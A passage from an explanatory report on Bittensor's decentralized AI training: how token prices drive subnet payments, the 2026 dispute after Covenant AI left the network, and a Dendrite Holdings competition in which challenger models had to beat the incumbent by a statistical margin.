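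A node's score determines its share of a project's payments, but the total depends on the market price of the project's own token. A higher price brings the project a larger share of Bittensor's rewards. This arrangement became contentious in April 2026, when Covenant AI left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, with whom he had co-written the original Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network and suspending payments to Covenant AI's projects. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of the projects' tokens, which affected payments in the same way as anyone else's sale. Even on Steeves's account, a large investor can reduce what nodes earn without changing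 their scores.

A later run in the same part of Bittensor compared whole models instead of scoring updates. In the competition behind Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which ran from June to August 2026, participants took the best model so far, trained it however they liked and submitted the result. The evaluator ran both models on the same text. The challenger won only if a statistical lower bound on its average improvement in loss exceeded a set margin, normally 0.0015. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests. At the default significance level of 0.001, luck alone should account for about two of those wins.

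This keeps one bad update from spoiling an average, because nothing is averaged. The drawback is that every losing challenger's work is wasted. The final 8.6-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. But Dendrite Holdings doesn't identify the training datasets or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, and nobody has independently reproduced the results.
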